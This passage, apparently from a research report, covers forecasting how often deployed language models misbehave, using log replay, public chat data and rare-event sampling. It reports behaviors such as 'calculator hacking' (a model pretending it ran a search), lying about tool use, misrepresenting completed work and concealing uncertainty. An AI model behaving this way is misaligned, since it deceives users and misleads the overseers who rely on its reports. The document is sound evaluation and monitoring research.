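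The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced errors like this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release. Suppose the forecast is 8 failures per 100,000, the replay on GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 10, and the actual rate is 20. The replay and actual rates come from the same model and the same users, so the factor of 2 between them must come from the replay environment. The factor of 1.25 between the forecast and the replay comes from the change in users' messages. The two errors can also have opposite effects and partly cancel.

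In the categories with the largest errors, the environment was the main cause. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that their replay software differed too much from the software that runs ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this.

Using more recent messages may reduce the remaining error. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt could explain some of that.

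The simulation also beat the forecasts from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but this comparison is not confirmatory. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the replay software and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. In those new forecasts, simulation beat Challenging Prompts in eight categories (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, they fixed a mistake that had made the Challenging Prompts estimates less accurate. They also corrected GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts from 74 to 267.7, which made the comparison with the old rates less favorable to simulation.

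The search for new misbehavior has succeeded once so far. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of that model's simulated deployment would have found it before release. The audit was retrospective and the behavior was fairly common, so this is limited evidence that the method would catch something rarer.

Coding agents are harder to replay because they read files, run programs and send requests to other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model comparing real and simulated sessions picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, where 50% would be chance, once the simulator had access to the original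 session, the code as it stood at the time, read-only connections and a database of past tool responses.

OpenAI now reports such simulations when it releases a model. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, according to OpenAI's system card. Because both models ran the same tasks, an error in the environment that affects both equally would matter less.

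### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can't replay private logs, but they can replay WildChat, the public log of ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of its conversations. Forecasts from these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private logs. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time.

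*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with production rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the true rate. If the forecast is 10 failures per 100,000, the true rate could therefore be 1 or 100. This accuracy is enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to check whether a failure rate is below a release limit.

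The forecasts were much worse for six categories connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. They probably calculated the two figures differently, and a few extreme cases may account for the larger one. Some gap is plausible, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations in their sample have at most two user messages, and few resemble work with tools. Even so, WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about its real rate.

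Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the grader uses to judge whether the model meant to deceive. Removing this reasoning raised the average error for misalignment categories from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

All these checks used OpenAI's models, and WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so it may predict other companies' failure rates less well. Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies and ranked the models. Eleven of them also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial test conversations, and the two rankings closely matched for those models. This match doesn't show that WildChat predicts production failure rates, since neither ranking is based on them. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that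 both rankings may mainly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the serious misbehavior that Petri is designed to find.

An outside evaluator could also weight WildChat conversations to match a provider's published statistics on topics and languages. Exchangeability would be easier to defend than with red-team prompts, because real users wrote the messages for their own purposes.

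### Testing more of the conversations likely to fail

Replay mostly tests messages that almost never cause a failure. For rare failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, then correcting for the uneven sampling.

Suppose a log has 100,000 conversations, and a classifier flags 1,000 of them as risky. The developer tests the new model on all the flagged conversations and on a random 1,000 of the rest.

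| Group | In the log | Tested | Failures | Weight | Estimated failures in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Not flagged | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 99 | 99 |

The estimated failure rate is 149/100,000, or 0.149%. The raw rate is 51/2,000, or 2.55%, about 17 times as high.

In general, if conversation i has a probability πᵢ of entering the test, the estimate is

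R̂ = (1/N) Σ Yᵢ / πᵢ,

summed over the tested conversations, where N is the number in the log. This looks like transport weighting, but the analyst knows the probabilities because the analyst chose them. The classifier can be poor, or biased against certain users, and the estimate will still be right on average. The developer only has to give every conversation a known chance of selection above zero. Testing the flagged conversations alone would have given 50/100,000, or 0.05%, with no sign that two thirds of the estimated failures were missing.

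The estimate in this example is not very precise, because 99 of the 149 estimated failures come from one conversation. The 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.60%. The standard error is 0.099 percentage points, larger than the 0.086 points expected from 2,000 conversations chosen at random. With these failure rates, the best split of 2,000 tests would be about 130 flagged conversations and 1,870 others, which would cut the standard error to 0.075 points.

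Testing every flagged conversation still has the advantage of giving the developer 50 failures to study, while a random sample would give about three. It would also be much more precise with a better classifier. If the classifier had flagged 148 of the 149 failing conversations, the standard error would have been about 0.01 points. The developer could use the old model's graded replies to help choose the groups, because messages that made the old model fail are more likely to make the new one fail.

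### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI says its replay method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Importance sampling extends the two-group design to a continuous range of probabilities. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. Then

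Pr(failure in use) = E[ Y × p(x)/q(x) ],

where the average is over inputs drawn from q. Suppose the analyst finds a q under which 10% of inputs cause a failure, and each failing input is 100,000 times as likely as it is in real use. A test of 1,000 inputs would give about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/100,000, for an estimate of one in a million. Random sampling would need millions of inputs to find a few such failures.

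Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating the probability of rare failures on models with one, two and four layers. A "failure" meant that the model's top choice was a particular token (a word or piece of a word). They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and established the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method then estimated these values using only about 65,000 model runs. Importance sampling did best. A second approach, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates into its tail, also beat random sampling.

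Neither result carries over easily to deployment logs. Importance sampling requires the probability p(x) of each input, which Wu and Hilton could calculate because they built their inputs from independently drawn tokens. A deployment log provides a sample from p, but no one can calculate the probability that a user will type a particular message.

The methods also have trouble with the rarest failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no failing input and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's evaluation adjusted such estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a developer would not have those probabilities.

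Parulekar and Liu propose splitting the rare event into stages. If there are six levels, and an internal state has a one in ten chance of reaching each level after reaching the one before, its chance of reaching the last is one in a million, but the analyst only has to estimate probabilities of one in ten. The method searches the model's internal activity instead of its inputs. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, it beat the best earlier method on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied it on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, one of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about a catastrophic failure might prefer overestimates. All of these models are much smaller than the ones companies deploy.

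Angell and colleagues avoid the problem of unknown input probabilities because their method, described earlier, weights replies instead of inputs. A model calculates the probability of every reply it writes, so the analyst knows the weights exactly. The method needed only 500 replies to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's parameters, which a developer has but an outside evaluator usually doesn't.

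A developer could combine this with replay by estimating the failure probability for each logged message, rather than grading one reply, and averaging those probabilities. That would remove most of the chance variation in the replies, but it would not make up for a sample that happened to miss the most dangerous messages. Angell and colleagues tested harmful requests and small sets of leading questions, and left estimating rates for ordinary users to future work.

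**Forecasting from extremes.** *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the worst prompt in a larger deployment will be. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it draws out a given behavior. The failure rate R(m) is the average of these probabilities over users' messages, but the paper focuses mainly on the largest ones.

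Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that −log Q(n) follows a power law in n, so it shrinks by the same fraction each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) falls by a third, from 6 to 4. At the same rate, it falls to 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the power law to the ten highest values in the test.

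They tried this on AI-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability of harmful output among 90,000 prompts, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence because that requires little computation, but a real failure could take many other forms.

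The method extrapolates to more prompts of the same kind. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when the distributions differ. A forecast from red-team prompts would describe a deployment in which every user behaves like a red teamer. Weighting the prompts first might help, but a fit to ten prompts would be fragile if a few of them had most of the weight.

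### When red-team weights are still needed

Replaying conversations and sampling them with known probabilities both require the text of users' messages. Evaluators lack this text in three common situations.

A provider may have deleted the text of its conversations and kept only fields such as topic, language and date. The evaluator can't run the new model on deleted messages, so they have to estimate its behavior from results on other prompts. If the provider still has recent text, it can replay those conversations before deleting them, and use the surviving fields to weight the results toward an earlier period.

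Outside evaluators who receive only summary statistics can weight red-team prompts to match those statistics, or replay public conversations. Public conversations seem the better starting point for ordinary chat failures, because Sheahan and Carroll have checked them against production rates. But evaluators may have only red-team prompts for agentic work or dangerous requests that WildChat users rarely made.

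A new product has no log, so the developer has to guess the mix of messages from a similar product or a survey, and the weights will be only as accurate as that guess. A small beta test would replace the guess with real messages. If users agree to let the developer keep the text, the developer could also replay those messages on the next version.

Replaying conversations with a new model takes more work than reweighting existing results, but that alone is a weak reason to prefer reweighting. In the earlier three-topic example, 1,000 reweighted red-team prompts gave about as much precision as 111 equally weighted ones. Replaying a few hundred logged messages could estimate the overall failure rate more precisely, without assuming exchangeability.

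### Checking the weights against a released model

A developer can test transport weights directly on a model that is already deployed. The developer weights the pre-release red-team results to match the logs from a set period after release, and fixes the estimate before looking at any outcomes. The grader used for the red-team results then scores a random sample of the model's real replies from that period, and the developer compares the result with the estimate. The red-team test should use the same safeguards as the product, or the comparison will mix errors from the weights with errors from the difference in safeguards.

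Suppose the model in the three-topic example is now public, and grading its real replies gives these results.

| Topic | Share of logs | Red-team failure rate | Failure rate in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 95% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Health | 4.5% | 5% | 3% |
| Dangerous | 0.5% | 20% | 2.4% |
| All, weighted to the logs | 100% | 1.275% | 0.907% |

The raw red-team rate of 13.6% is 15 times the true rate, and weighting reduces the estimate to 1.4 times the true rate. But the estimate for dangerous topics is still more than eight times the true rate, as in the earlier wording example. Everyday messages dominate the total, so an accurate total is weak evidence that exchangeability holds for the messages that matter most to safety.

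Comparing failure rates within each topic directly tests exchangeability. It measures the gap that analysts have to assume when they run a sensitivity analysis before release.

The test needs enough graded replies in each group. Dangerous topics make up one message in 200, so a random sample of 200,000 messages would contain about 1,000 of them and 24 failures. Sampling by topic at known probabilities would yield the same counts with far fewer replies to grade. The developer should also compare the weighted estimate with simpler alternatives, such as the previous model's failure rate and the result of replay. The GPT-5.4 forecasts showed that a method can correlate well with production rates and still be no better than assuming nothing will change.

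Comparing Challenging Prompts with production rates was only part of such a test because the comparison used no transport weights. Some of the medical studies that Manke-Reimers and colleagues reviewed had the outcome data needed for a full test.

One release is not enough to establish a correction. In the example, dividing the next model's result for dangerous topics by eight would work only if the ratio stayed the same, but the corresponding ratio for Challenging Prompts varied widely between models.
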